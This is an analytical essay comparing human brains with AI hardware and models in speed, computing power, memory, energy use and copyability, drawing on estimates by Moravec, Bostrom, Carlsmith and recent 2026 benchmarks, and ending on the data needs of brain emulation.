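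In the discussion under Erdil's post, an engineer who works on AI chips replied that a model need not share general-purpose hardware. One could build a separate multiplier for every weight, pass each layer's results straight to the next, and run the system at GPU clock rates. Assuming the brain runs at 1 kHz, the engineer estimated a speedup of around a million. A model with 175 billion parameters would need about 310,000 times as many multipliers as one H100 contains. Erdil called the proposal speculative and objected that signals could not cross so much silicon within one clock cycle. The engineer then suggested splitting the design into about 10,000 chips with optical links, each chip with its own clock. Another commenter pointed to machines like Cerebras's, which keep the model in on-chip memory.

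Both designs now exist in some form. Taalas, a Canadian start-up, built a chip with Llama 3.1 8B wired permanently into the silicon. Bajic reports in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that it generates about 17,000 tokens a second for a single user. That is about 59 microseconds per token, less than the time Erdil gives for one efficient multiplication. According to Taalas, the chip has 53 billion transistors and measures 815 square millimetres, as large as a big GPU. It holds only this one small model from 2024. Taalas also compressed the weights to between 3 and 6 bits each, which Bajic acknowledges reduced quality somewhat.

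Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a harder test because it has a trillion parameters, though its mixture-of-experts design uses only 32 billion of them for each token. VentureBeat (2026) reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis timed it at 981 tokens a second on about 20 Cerebras systems, with speculative decoding. That was 6.7 times as fast as the fastest GPU-based provider, which ran at about 146 tokens a second, and 23 times as fast as the median provider, at about 43.

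OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 Sol at two speeds, which allows a cleaner comparison. *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the version on Cerebras hardware generates up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times the standard speed. This implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens a second. Cerebras says both versions use the same weights, numerical precision and reasoning settings.

Amazon's Ergo, launched in December 2026, is a mixture of experts that uses about 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion parameters for each token. It runs at more than 400 tokens a second on the company's ordinary AI chip, according to The Korea Times' *Amazon unveils new open-weight AI model, faster chip at annual conference* (2026). Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo open-weight AI model and Trainium3SR chip* reports speeds of up to 2,200 tokens a second on a new system that keeps the entire model in on-chip memory.

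| Date | Model and hardware | Parameters used per token | Tokens per second, one user | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Erdil's estimate for a large model on GPUs | – | 50 | 20 ms |
| February 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B, Taalas | 8 billion | 17,000 | 0.06 ms |
| May 2026 | Kimi K2.6, Cerebras | 32 billion | 981 | 1.0 ms |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | undisclosed | about 54 | 19 ms |
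| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Cerebras | undisclosed | up to 750 | 1.3 ms |
| December 2026 | Ergo, Amazon's on-chip-memory system | 55 billion | up to 2,200 | 0.45 ms |

Erdil's estimate of 50 tokens a second described the normal speed of serving a large model well, and OpenAI's standard service still ran within 10 percent of it two years later. As a limit on what machines can do, however, the estimate was too low by a factor of 15 to 44 for large models. Even Taalas's small model runs only 340 times as fast as Erdil's estimate, far short of the engineer's million. Davies and colleagues came closest. They expected hardware to pass 2,000 tokens a second per user and thought that 10,000 would need smaller models, shorter texts or new algorithms.

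Clock rate matters once a design is fixed. In August 2026 Cerebras introduced the CS-4, whose processor has the same transistor count, cores and memory as its predecessor. The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* relays The Register's conclusion that it is the old chip with the clock doubled from 1.4 to 2.8 GHz. Xie, Shan and Chu (2026), in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, found that each user gets twice as many tokens a second. Because the weights and arithmetic are on one piece of silicon, everything speeds up together. But clock rate is a poor way to compare different designs, since an H100 has a faster clock than the old Cerebras chip and runs Llama 3.1 8B at a small fraction of that chip's speed.

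Cerebras also advertises more than 1,000 tokens a second on models of over 10 trillion parameters. Cerebras (2026) notes beneath the chart that it extrapolated this number from internal tests.

### Tokens against human words

Fifty tokens a second is about ten times human reading speed, although Erdil described it as not far from that speed. Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review of 190 studies put silent reading of English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, or 5.3 tokens a second. People speak at about 150 words a minute in conversation, and a 2018 study of 168,000 volunteers by Vivek Dhakal and colleagues found an average typing speed of 52 words a minute.

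| Activity | Words per minute | Tokens per second | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Cerebras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | 52 | 1.2 | 47 times faster | 650 times faster |
| Speaking | 150 | 3.3 | 16 times faster | 225 times faster |
| Reading | 238 | 5.3 | 10 times faster | 140 times faster |

The formula at the start of the section shows where the millions went. Cerebras's older chip, at 1.4 GHz, completes 7 million clock cycles for each 5-millisecond step of the brain. Someone speaking at a normal pace takes 0.3 seconds per token, about 60 such steps. The chip, at 750 tokens a second, takes 1.87 million cycles per token:

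7,000,000 × 60 ÷ 1,870,000 ≈ 225

The machine's components are seven million times faster than the brain's, but it produces language 225 times faster because it takes some 30,000 times as many cycles to produce a token as the brain takes steps to do the same.

Words are a crude unit, so researchers have also measured human output in bits. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister surveyed tasks from typing to memory contests and found that people produce about 10 bits a second in nearly all of them. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate counts only distinctions that change the outcome of the task. A typist's rate is the number of characters typed per second multiplied by the information in each character. Letters in English text are so predictable from context that each carries only about one bit. A fast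 typist at 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, therefore produces 10 bits a second. By the same method, GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware produces about 2,800 bits a second, 280 times as much.

The estimate of 10 bits a second depends heavily on what one counts. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits a second. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports Sauerbrei and Pruszynski's objection that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which occupies most of the nervous system's neurons. For speech, *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites about 39 bits a second at the level of sounds and about 13 at the level of words.

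None of these rates measures thinking. A chess player who spends ten minutes choosing one of 30 legal moves produces about five bits, but in that time the brain could have taken 120,000 steps of 5 milliseconds. Tokens are also a poor unit of thought. Many models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and two models may need very different amounts for the same problem. Counting words has a similar problem for people, who can settle a question without putting it into words.

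### Neurons rebuilt in silicon

Simulating neurons avoids this problem of units, because if a machine reproduces the same spikes in the same order, its speedup is the time the biological neurons take divided by the time the machine takes.

The fastest such machines are analog. They represent each neuron with a small circuit whose voltage obeys the same equation as the neuron's, instead of calculating that voltage. A real membrane's time constant, its capacitance divided by its conductance, is around 20 milliseconds. On a chip with 2 picofarads and 1 microsiemens, it is 2 microseconds, which is 10,000 times shorter. Karlheinz Meier, Johannes Schemmel and colleagues at Heidelberg University built a series of chips on this principle. An early one had 384 neurons and about 100,000 synapses and ran up to 100,000 times faster than biology. Its wafer-sized successor had room for almost 200,000 neurons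 and ran 10,000 times faster than biology. The later BrainScaleS-2 chip runs about 1,000 times faster than biology.

The components allow such speeds. Communication is harder, because spike traffic grows in proportion to the speedup. If 200,000 neurons each fire ten times a second in biological time, a machine running 10,000 times faster has to deliver 20 billion spikes every second.

Most large digital simulations have run slower than real time. In 2005 Eugene Izhikevich simulated one second of activity in a model with 100 billion simple neurons and nearly a quadrillion synapses. This took 50 days on 27 processors, 4.3 million times slower than real time. Storing the synapses would have taken about 10,000 terabytes, far more than the cluster had, so the program had to regenerate the connections at every time step. In 2013 Markus Diesmann and colleagues used Japan's K computer, with almost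 83,000 processors, to simulate one second of activity in 1.73 billion neurons. This took 40 minutes, 2,400 times slower than real time. In 2025 researchers from Japan and the Allen Institute in Seattle used K's successor, Fugaku, to simulate the whole mouse cortex. Their model had only about 9 million neurons but was much more detailed, with each cell divided into many electrical compartments. Each second of activity took about 32 seconds to simulate.

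Small digital models of brain tissue can run faster than the tissue itself. In 2023, a group in Aachen and Jülich used a cluster of reprogrammable chips to run a standard model of one square millimetre of cortex, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, at about 20 times real-time speed.

These results are compatible because the simulations differ in the number of neurons, the detail of each one and the hardware. Izhikevich's took 50 days mostly because it ran a brain-sized network on 27 processors. Adding hardware helps until communication between processors limits the speed. Suppose that the processors must exchange spikes once for every millisecond of simulated time, which is about how long a real neuron takes to trigger the next. If each exchange takes 1.5 microseconds, as Davies and colleagues assume for a system of many chips, the speedup cannot exceed about 670. Bostrom's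 example of an emulation running 10,000 times faster than a brain would need exchanges of 0.1 microseconds or less. No digital system on record is that fast at such a scale, though the gap is not absurdly large. So far, none of these simulations thinks.

### Timing the same task

For a system that is not a copy of a brain, the fairest measure of speed is the time it takes to finish a given task to a given standard. The standard must stay fixed because lowering it is an easy way to gain speed. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark writes more than 1,200 tokens a second, but it is a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex. When Willison asked both models to draw a pelican on a bicycle, the slower GPT-5.3-Codex produced a much better drawing.

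The task time also includes steps that the token rate doesn't measure. In the Kimi K2.6 test, Cerebras took 5.6 seconds to read a 10,000-token request, reason about it and write a 500-token answer, while Moonshot's own service took 163.7 seconds. At 981 tokens a second, writing the answer takes only half a second of the 5.6.

Amdahl's law, the formula for parallel processors, holds for anything that speeds up part of a job. Let a job take time *T*, and let *f* be the fraction of it that speeds up by a factor *s*. The rest takes as long as before, so the new time is

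(1 − *f*)*T* + *fT*/*s*

and dividing the old time by the new one gives

speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

The two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol make a good test case, because only the hardware differs. Cerebras reports that the fast version finished professional tasks from the GDPval benchmark 5.6 times sooner than the standard one, on a sample matched for quality. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic problems, it was 6.9 times faster. Both are well short of the 14-fold gain in token speed. If token speed really rose 14-fold on these tasks, the formula can run backwards:

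1 ÷ 5.6 = (1 − *f*) + *f*/14, so *f* ≈ 0.88

About 88 percent of the original time went into writing tokens, and the other 12 percent into things like running programs and waiting for tools. Even an infinitely fast model would finish the GDPval tasks only 8.7 times as fast. For the exam questions, the share of time spent writing tokens (*f*) is about 0.92, which limits the speedup to about 12.6 times. These are a vendor's measurements, and 14 is a maximum, so the true share of time spent on other things may be smaller.

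Quality is rarely this constant in comparisons between different models. Amazon reports that Ergo took an average of 14.3 minutes on software engineering tasks that took Kimi K3.1 Pro 21.7 minutes. But Kimi scored higher on one of the coding benchmarks that Mint cites, so some of the extra time may have improved its work.

GDPval also compares models with people, using tasks such as legal briefs and engineering designs that took experienced professionals about seven hours on average. In 2025 OpenAI reported that leading models finished these tasks roughly 100 times faster, counting only the time the model was running. The best model matched or beat the professionals on just under half of them. Including the time for an expert to check the results and redo the failures reduced GPT-5's gain to less than 1.5-fold. Better models should need fewer repairs, but checking takes human time however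 fast the model is. If checking takes an hour, a seven-hour task can be completed at most seven times faster.

The outside world imposes the same kind of limit. Take a ten-hour research job with nine hours of thinking and one hour of waiting for a chemical reaction. A mind that thinks 1,000 times faster gets through the nine hours in 32 seconds. The reaction still takes an hour:

10 hours ÷ 1 hour and 32 seconds ≈ 9.9

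Suppose a task takes a person nine hours of thinking and one hour of waiting. A mind that thinks 1,000 times faster but waits just as long would finish the task about 9.9 times as fast, and thinking a million times faster would only raise this to about 10. If both had to wait only six minutes, the mind that thinks 1,000 times faster would finish about 83 times as fast as the person. As thinking speeds up, the share of the task spent waiting soon matters more than the speed of thought.

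But that share isn't fixed. A fast thinker who must wait an hour for each result has good reason to run many experiments at once, choose them more carefully, or replace some with calculation. OpenAI's researchers used to start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results the next morning. OpenAI says they are beginning to fit several rounds into a working day with the faster version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

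## Comparing size, energy and number of copies

A data centre can run many minds at once, and the number depends on how much computing each one needs. Researchers estimate how many arithmetic operations on decimal numbers per second (FLOP/s) would be enough for a computer to do everything a brain can do. They cannot measure this directly in a brain, because neurons do not do this kind of arithmetic. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, compares the estimate to working out how many bricks would be enough to build a bridge that does the job of a steel one. A better design might need far fewer bricks.

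### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs already did a similar job. About a million nerve fibres lead from the retina to the brain. Moravec assumed that each one reports an edge or a movement in a small patch of the image, about ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for one such detection:

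10⁶ × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second

Moravec reckoned that the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which brings the total to 10¹⁴.

Chess provided a check on Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while examining 200 million positions a second. An ordinary program would have needed about 3 × 10¹² instructions a second to do the same, which is a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but nobody had measured that share, so the agreement is weak evidence for the estimate.

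Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina can do things like anticipate motion and adapt to different lighting. Carlsmith's very uncertain estimate is that neural networks that predict the retina's firing patterns need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. The factor for scaling from the retina to the whole brain is just as uncertain. The retina has about 100 million neurons, so by neuron count the brain is only 860 times as large. Carlsmith considers factors from 10³ to 10⁶. Multiplying Moravec's figure by these factors gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain, and multiplying the neural network estimate gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰.

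Image recognition provides another starting point. EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, uses about 10⁹ FLOP per picture. People recognise about ten pictures a second, so keeping up with them takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. In Carlsmith's middle case, matching human performance fully would take 100 times as much, and the task occupies up to 0.1 percent of the brain's capacity:

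10¹⁰ × 100 ÷ 0.001 = 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

If the share is 0.01 percent, the answer is 10¹⁶. Carlsmith calls these inputs "very made-up", and other choices give answers from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷.

### Counting signals, energy and traffic

Carlsmith gives most weight to a method that counts the signals between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and an average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes reach a synapse every second. A simple model of a spike's effect on the next cell takes about one FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100, in case the real effect is more complicated:

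(10¹³ to 10¹⁵) × (1 to 100) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The model must also compute when each neuron fires. A budget of 100 to a million FLOP/s for each of 10¹¹ neurons gives the same range. How much compute learning needs is very uncertain, but it may well need no more, because synapses change more slowly than spikes arrive. Carlsmith expects the brain's other signals, such as slow chemical ones and local electric fields, to add little to the total, because they are slower, less precise, rarer or less clearly relevant than spikes.

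The assumed firing rate matters as much here as it did for speed. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses, 100 spikes a second and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which Bostrom rounded to 10¹⁷ operations a second. At one spike a second, the same calculation gives 2.5 × 10¹⁵.

Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, avoided firing rates altogether. A spike in a myelinated axon jumps about a millimetre at a time. Each jump discharges a stretch of membrane with a capacitance of about 9 × 10⁻¹³ farads, which then has to recharge to 0.11 volts. The stored energy is half the capacitance times the voltage squared, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. If 10 watts of the brain's power went into such jumps,

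10 ÷ (5 × 10⁻¹⁵) = 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps per second

Merkle estimated that a signal passes roughly one synapse per millimetre, so this limit also applies to synaptic operations. He estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, allowing for the other methods.

Physics sets a looser limit. A 20-watt computer that used only the theoretical minimum energy to erase information could do about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith doubts that matching the brain takes more than this, but it isn't a strict limit because the brain's operations might not resemble FLOPs.

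Carlsmith's last method is based on communication. AI Impacts estimated how many connections the brain's spikes cross each second and compared this with a supercomputer benchmark. Supercomputers have about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each connection they can cross per second, which puts the brain at 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Paul Christiano's rough comparison with a single GPU, Nvidia's V100, suggests 10¹⁴ or less. Carlsmith vetted neither estimate, and they differ by at least a factor of 100, which is a good reason not to rely on this method.

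Overall, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform the brain's tasks, given the right software, and puts the chance that they require more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10 percent. Carlsmith also warns that the experts consulted may have leaned towards low figures. The estimate is too uncertain to support a date or ranking that depends on a factor of three, but it can support conclusions that would still hold if it were off by a factor of 100 in either direction.

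### How much one neuron computes

In 2015 the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers argued that the usual estimates of the brain's computing power were far too low because they treat a neuron as a simple adding device. Dendrites can produce their own spikes, which open channels in neighbouring branches, amplify the signals there and sometimes make the whole cell fire. Dettmers compared one neuron with a small convolutional network, a type of neural network used for images, and thought that discoveries such as dendritic spikes raised the estimates by many orders of magnitude.

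In 2020, David Beniaguev and colleagues built a detailed computer model of one large cortical neuron and trained neural networks to predict its spikes from its inputs, millisecond by millisecond. The networks needed five to eight layers to match the model well. Carlsmith notes that at this rate the whole brain could need about 10²¹ FLOP/s, or 10¹⁰ per neuron.

But the size of that network measures how hard it is to imitate a neuron with one particular tool. A program that needs less computation might predict the same spikes, and a mind may not need every spike to be right, because neurons are noisy and many carry overlapping information. Moravec's estimate assumed that programs could reproduce the combined work of a thousand neurons without modelling any of them individually.

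Counting the activity of parts can also give a badly wrong estimate for a machine whose workings are fully understood. Counting one operation per clock cycle for each of an H100's 80 billion transistors gives about 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations a second. The chip actually does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 160,000 times fewer.

Language models now offer better evidence than Carlsmith had in 2020. Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion parameters per token and therefore about 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, plus some extra for long texts. At the pace of human speech, 3.3 tokens a second, that comes to about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s. Language is only part of what a brain does, but if the brain's work required 10²¹ FLOP/s, everything else would have to take almost five billion times as much computation as fluent conversation. Dettmers's objection is a strong argument that copying real neurons would take a lot of computation, but a much weaker argument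 that building machines to do the same tasks would.

### Brain equivalents in a chip and in a data centre

Nvidia's Rubin GPU does 3.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s when training a model and 5 × 10¹⁶ when running one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* (2026). If one brain equivalent is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, one chip provides 35 to 50 brain equivalents. These figures are for operations on 4-bit numbers, which are less precise than the 16-bit numbers behind the H100's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Four bits may be nearly enough for a synapse, though, since its strength carries about 4.7 bits of information, according to an estimate cited by Olin-Ammentorp.

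Memory gives a very different answer. At 4.7 bits per synapse, 10¹⁴ synapses hold 59 terabytes and 10¹⁵ hold 590. A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes:

59,000 ÷ 288 ≈ 205

So storing one brain's synapses would take the memory of between 205 and 2,050 of these chips, though each chip can do enough arithmetic for at least 35 brains.

The memory bandwidth needed depends on how the program works. If it reads a synapse's strength only when a spike arrives, one brain needs 5.9 to 590 terabytes a second. Each Rubin GPU delivers 22, so 205 of them provide more than enough, at least on paper. A program that read every synapse at every step, as a language model reads its weights, would have no real speed advantage per step, because a Rubin GPU takes 13 milliseconds to read its full memory once, as long as one of the brain's slower steps.

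NVIDIA sells these chips in groups of 40 racks. Each group has 1,152 Rubin GPUs and delivers 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 60,000 brain equivalents in arithmetic speed. The GPUs' 332 terabytes of memory would hold the synapses of five brains at the low estimate and about half of one brain at the high estimate.

The memory problem is worst for detailed copies of different people, and other software may need far less memory. A model with a trillion parameters at 4 bits each takes up 500 gigabytes, which fits on two chips. Copies of one model can also share a single set of weights, so each needs extra memory only for its own recent experience.

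Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the computing hardware at OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, at about 824 megawatts. Epoch AI also lists the site's capacity as equal to a million H100s. One gigawatt of this hardware would therefore equal about 1.2 million H100s, or 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. If the gigawatt also has to cover cooling, the figure drops to between 0.9 and 1 million H100s. The equivalent number of brains depends almost entirely on the estimate used for the brain's computing speed.

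| FLOP/s per brain | Where the figure comes from | Brain equivalents per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Carlsmith's signal count, low end | 120 million |
| 10¹⁴ | Moravec's retina method | 12 million |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith's "more likely than not enough" | 1.2 million |
| 10¹⁷ | Carlsmith's signal count, high end | 12,000 |
| 10²¹ | a deep network for every neuron | 1 |

If H100s supplied all this computing, they would have 97,000 terabytes of memory. That is enough to store the synapses of 160 to 1,600 different brains, far fewer than the 1.2 million that computing power alone would allow.

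The world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, that is about one brain equivalent for every 550 people. This total is growing quickly, and the capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

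In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) forecasts that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. Shiller counts AI systems with traits such as lasting goals, a stable personality and general intelligence. One model that acts as a companion to a hundred users counts as a hundred minds, so the forecast is not comparable with a count of brain equivalents. Shiller expects demand to limit the numbers more than computing power will.

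### Energy per operation and per word

At Abilene, the power per H100 equivalent is 824 watts. If the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it does the same work on 20 watts, about a fortieth of the power.

A comparison of single operations does not depend on that estimate. Olin-Ammentorp multiplies the number of synapses by an average firing rate of 0.7 Hz and divides by 20 watts, which gives 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule for the brain. The Abilene hardware performs about 1.2 trillion FLOP per joule, and imitating one synaptic operation takes two FLOP, a multiplication and an addition. The brain is therefore 6 to 60 times as efficient. Most of the 170 AI chips in Olin-Ammentorp's survey also fall below the brain's lower figure, but a few that work with 4-bit or 8-bit numbers exceed it. If the trend continues, a digital multiplication could use no more energy than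 a synaptic operation within about ten years.

Language models already use less energy per word than a speaker's brain. Olin-Ammentorp assumes a typical speaking rate of 200 words a minute, at which the brain uses 6 joules per word. Twelve language models running on Nvidia GPUs used clearly less. Some of the brain's energy goes to seeing, hearing and running the body, but it cannot switch those jobs off to save power.

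The models' low figure depends on batching. Olin-Ammentorp describes the energy per token, with *b* users at once, as

*E* = (*mb* + *k*) ÷ *b* = *m* + *k*/*b*

where *k* is the cost of reading the weights, which the users share, and *m* is the cost that each user adds. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Running Llama 3.1 8B for one person at 62 tokens a second, it uses up to 11 joules per token, or 15 per word. With 32 users and the memory working at its maximum rate, the cost drops to about 0.2 joules per word. The brain reaches its 6 joules with a single user.

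Reasoning increases the energy a model uses per word of its answer. A model that writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before a 100-word answer generates about 51 tokens per word of the answer. Even at the batched rate, that uses 8 joules per word, or 800 joules for the whole answer. A person's brain uses 12,000 joules in ten minutes of thinking before speaking.

These numbers are changing quickly. Nvidia claims that its Vera Rubin system produces about ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the system it replaces (Hsiao, 2026, *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*).

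The brain has its largest lead in learning. A human body uses about 100 watts, or 22 megawatt-hours over the first 25 years of life. Olin-Ammentorp calculates that training a model with 10 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, takes about the same amount. The largest training runs use gigawatt-hours. One gigawatt-hour would sustain about 45 people from birth to age 25, but every copy of a trained model starts with everything the model learned.

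### What limits a brain and what limits a data centre

Birth restricts the size of a baby's head, which has to fit through the mother's pelvis. A newborn's brain has less than a third of its adult volume, so most growth happens afterwards and this limit bears only indirectly on adults. (Holly Dunsworth and colleagues argued in 2012 that the mother's energy supply sets the time of birth, more than the width of the pelvis does.)

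The limits that energy and distance place on brain size are harder to overcome. A human brain with ten times as many neurons, each the same size and using as much power as now, would need 200 watts, twice what the whole body uses. It would also be about 2.2 times as wide, so a signal that now takes 30 milliseconds to travel along a long fibre would take about 65. A larger brain is not necessarily more capable, either. Bostrom points out that whales and dolphins have larger cortices than people but no abstract language.

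The supply of electricity, chips, cooling and money limits how large a data centre can be. The largest site on Epoch AI's list, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware, as much power as 52 million human brains use. Microsoft's site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

Distance still matters inside such a site. Light takes 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre through glass fibre. That is 1/6,000 of the brain's 30 milliseconds, but long enough for a 2 GHz chip to go through 10,000 clock cycles. The 405-billion-parameter Llama model that Davies and colleagues studied needs 378 exchanges between chips for every token. Spreading it over a kilometre would add 1.9 milliseconds of waiting to each token, more than three times the delay they assumed for chips close together. Operators therefore keep each copy of a model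 on neighbouring chips and use the rest of the building for more copies.

### Copying, pausing and shared learning

Digital models can be copied exactly because engineers make every chip of a given type produce the same results despite small physical differences between chips, which takes extra energy. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton calls this immortal computation, because the same model can run on another machine when the first one breaks. He uses the term mortal computation for low-power analog hardware that learns to exploit its own quirks. What such a machine has learned works only on that machine and is lost with it, as happens with a brain. Part of the brain's energy advantage therefore has the same cause as part of its disadvantage in copying, and a designer who wants the energy savings may have to give up exact copying.

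A mortal system can pass on its knowledge only by teaching. The student watches the teacher and tries to imitate it, which is slow. At 10 bits a second, a person would need almost 13,000 years to transmit the 500 gigabytes of a trillion-parameter model. Two Rubin GPUs can transfer that much data in under a second.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists six advantages of digital intelligence that increase with more computing power: faster input and output, faster internal processing, a larger working memory, freedom to move between machines, exact copying, and shared learning. A copy includes the original's code and its memory of all its experiences. An operator can therefore train one specialist, start 10,000 copies in the morning and stop them at night. A stopped copy can resume years later exactly where it left off, and a backup can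 replace one that has gone wrong. A human brain still needs about 20 watts when the person is unconscious, and nobody can restore it to an earlier state.

Copies can also learn together. Suppose 1,000 identical copies each study different data. Each works out how its weights should change, and every copy then applies the average of those changes. The copies remain identical, and each has learned something from all the data. Hinton credits this method for chatbots knowing thousands of times more than any one person. The method adds breadth more than speed, because averaging 1,000 changes makes one step more reliable but does not replace 1,000 steps in a row.

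Sharing by averaging works only between copies with the same structure, and Genewein and colleagues note that watching another agent's experience may not be enough to learn which of its actions caused the result. They also mention Neil Lawrence's suggestion that slow communication has been good for people because it makes them build compact models of the world and of each other. A machine with fast connections might never need to develop such models.

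### How the hardware forecasts of 1998 turned out

Moravec and Bostrom both predicted when computers would match their estimates of the brain. Enough time has passed to check them.

| Forecast | Expected | Arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ operations a second in the best supercomputer (Bostrom) | 2004–2008 | 2005, IBM's Blue Gene/L |
| The same power in leading AI laboratories (Bostrom) | up to ten years later | 2016, Nvidia's DGX-1 |
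| 10¹⁷ operations a second in the best supercomputer (Bostrom) | 2015–2024 | 2018, IBM's Summit |
| 10¹⁴ operations a second for about $1,000 (Moravec) | 2020s | 2025, Nvidia's RTX 5090 |
| 100 terabytes of memory in the same machine (implied by Moravec) | 2020s | not yet |

The RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, went on sale at $1,999, or roughly $1,000 in 1998 prices. It does about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers. A FLOP on a graphics card is less flexible than the general-purpose instructions Moravec counted, but his forecast of the date was still good for one made 27 years earlier. Moravec had allowed some extra time. In 1998 a typical AI program ran at about 5 × 10⁸ instructions a second. If that had doubled every year, as Moravec thought it was, it would have reached 10¹⁴ in about 2016. At the 1.5-fold yearly growth in computing per dollar that Genewein and colleagues report,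 it would take until 2028.

Moravec observed that computers had always had about one byte of memory for each instruction per second. Both he and Bostrom expected this to continue, and Bostrom concluded that speed, not memory, would be the main hardware problem. The memory forecast was wrong, because the price of arithmetic fell much faster than the price of the memory that supplies its data. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, about 3,000 times less than Moravec's rule requires.

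The predicted hardware arrived on time without producing general machine intelligence. In his 2005 postscript, Bostrom noted that Blue Gene/L had passed Moravec's estimate and that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. In 2008 he still saw no major one. The economist Robin Hanson had objected in 1998 that Moravec's best examples of progress keeping pace with hardware, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that researchers already thought were short of computing power. Other fields, he suggested, might be short of knowledge instead. Moravec replied that intuitive thinking needs enormous amounts of both computing power and knowledge.

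By 2026 AI systems had both. Genewein and colleagues cite an AI-built proof about the equations of fluid flow and a 500,000-line program that AI translated into another programming language in under two weeks. Part of the long delay comes from the difference between running a mind and training one. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs about 10²⁴ FLOP by the age of 30. Blue Gene/L would have needed about 120 years to do that much computing, while the Abilene data centre needs 17 minutes at full speed.

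## Finding the software by reverse-engineering the brain

Computers with roughly the brain's estimated processing power have existed for about twenty years, so machine intelligence needed a suitable program as well as hardware. The brain proves that at least one such program exists. Researchers can try to copy a particular brain, work out how brains learn, or just borrow a useful idea. These aims require very different data, and researchers may learn little about the others by making progress on one.

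### Three things to take from a brain

Emulation, or copying a brain, is the most demanding approach. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes it from simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the brain, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of detail. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary. Asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model will probably invent one. An emulation of the writer would recall the memory, or report that there was none.

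A copy of a particular person therefore needs that person's synapses. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 analysis, allows about 100 bits for each of 170 trillion synapses, enough to record which cells it joins, where, how strongly and by what chemistry:

1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 100 = 1.7 × 10¹⁶ bits ≈ 2.1 petabytes

(The 4.7 bits per synapse used earlier covered strength alone.)

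The brain's learning algorithms, the rules by which experience changes its connections, must take up far less space than the wiring data, because the genome has to encode them. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs at 2 bits each, or 750 megabytes. That is about 2.8 million times less, and it also has to cover the rest of the body. But even a short program can be hard to find, and to find this one researchers would need to know how each type of neuron changes over minutes, hours and days in response to its inputs, which a map of a dead brain can't show.

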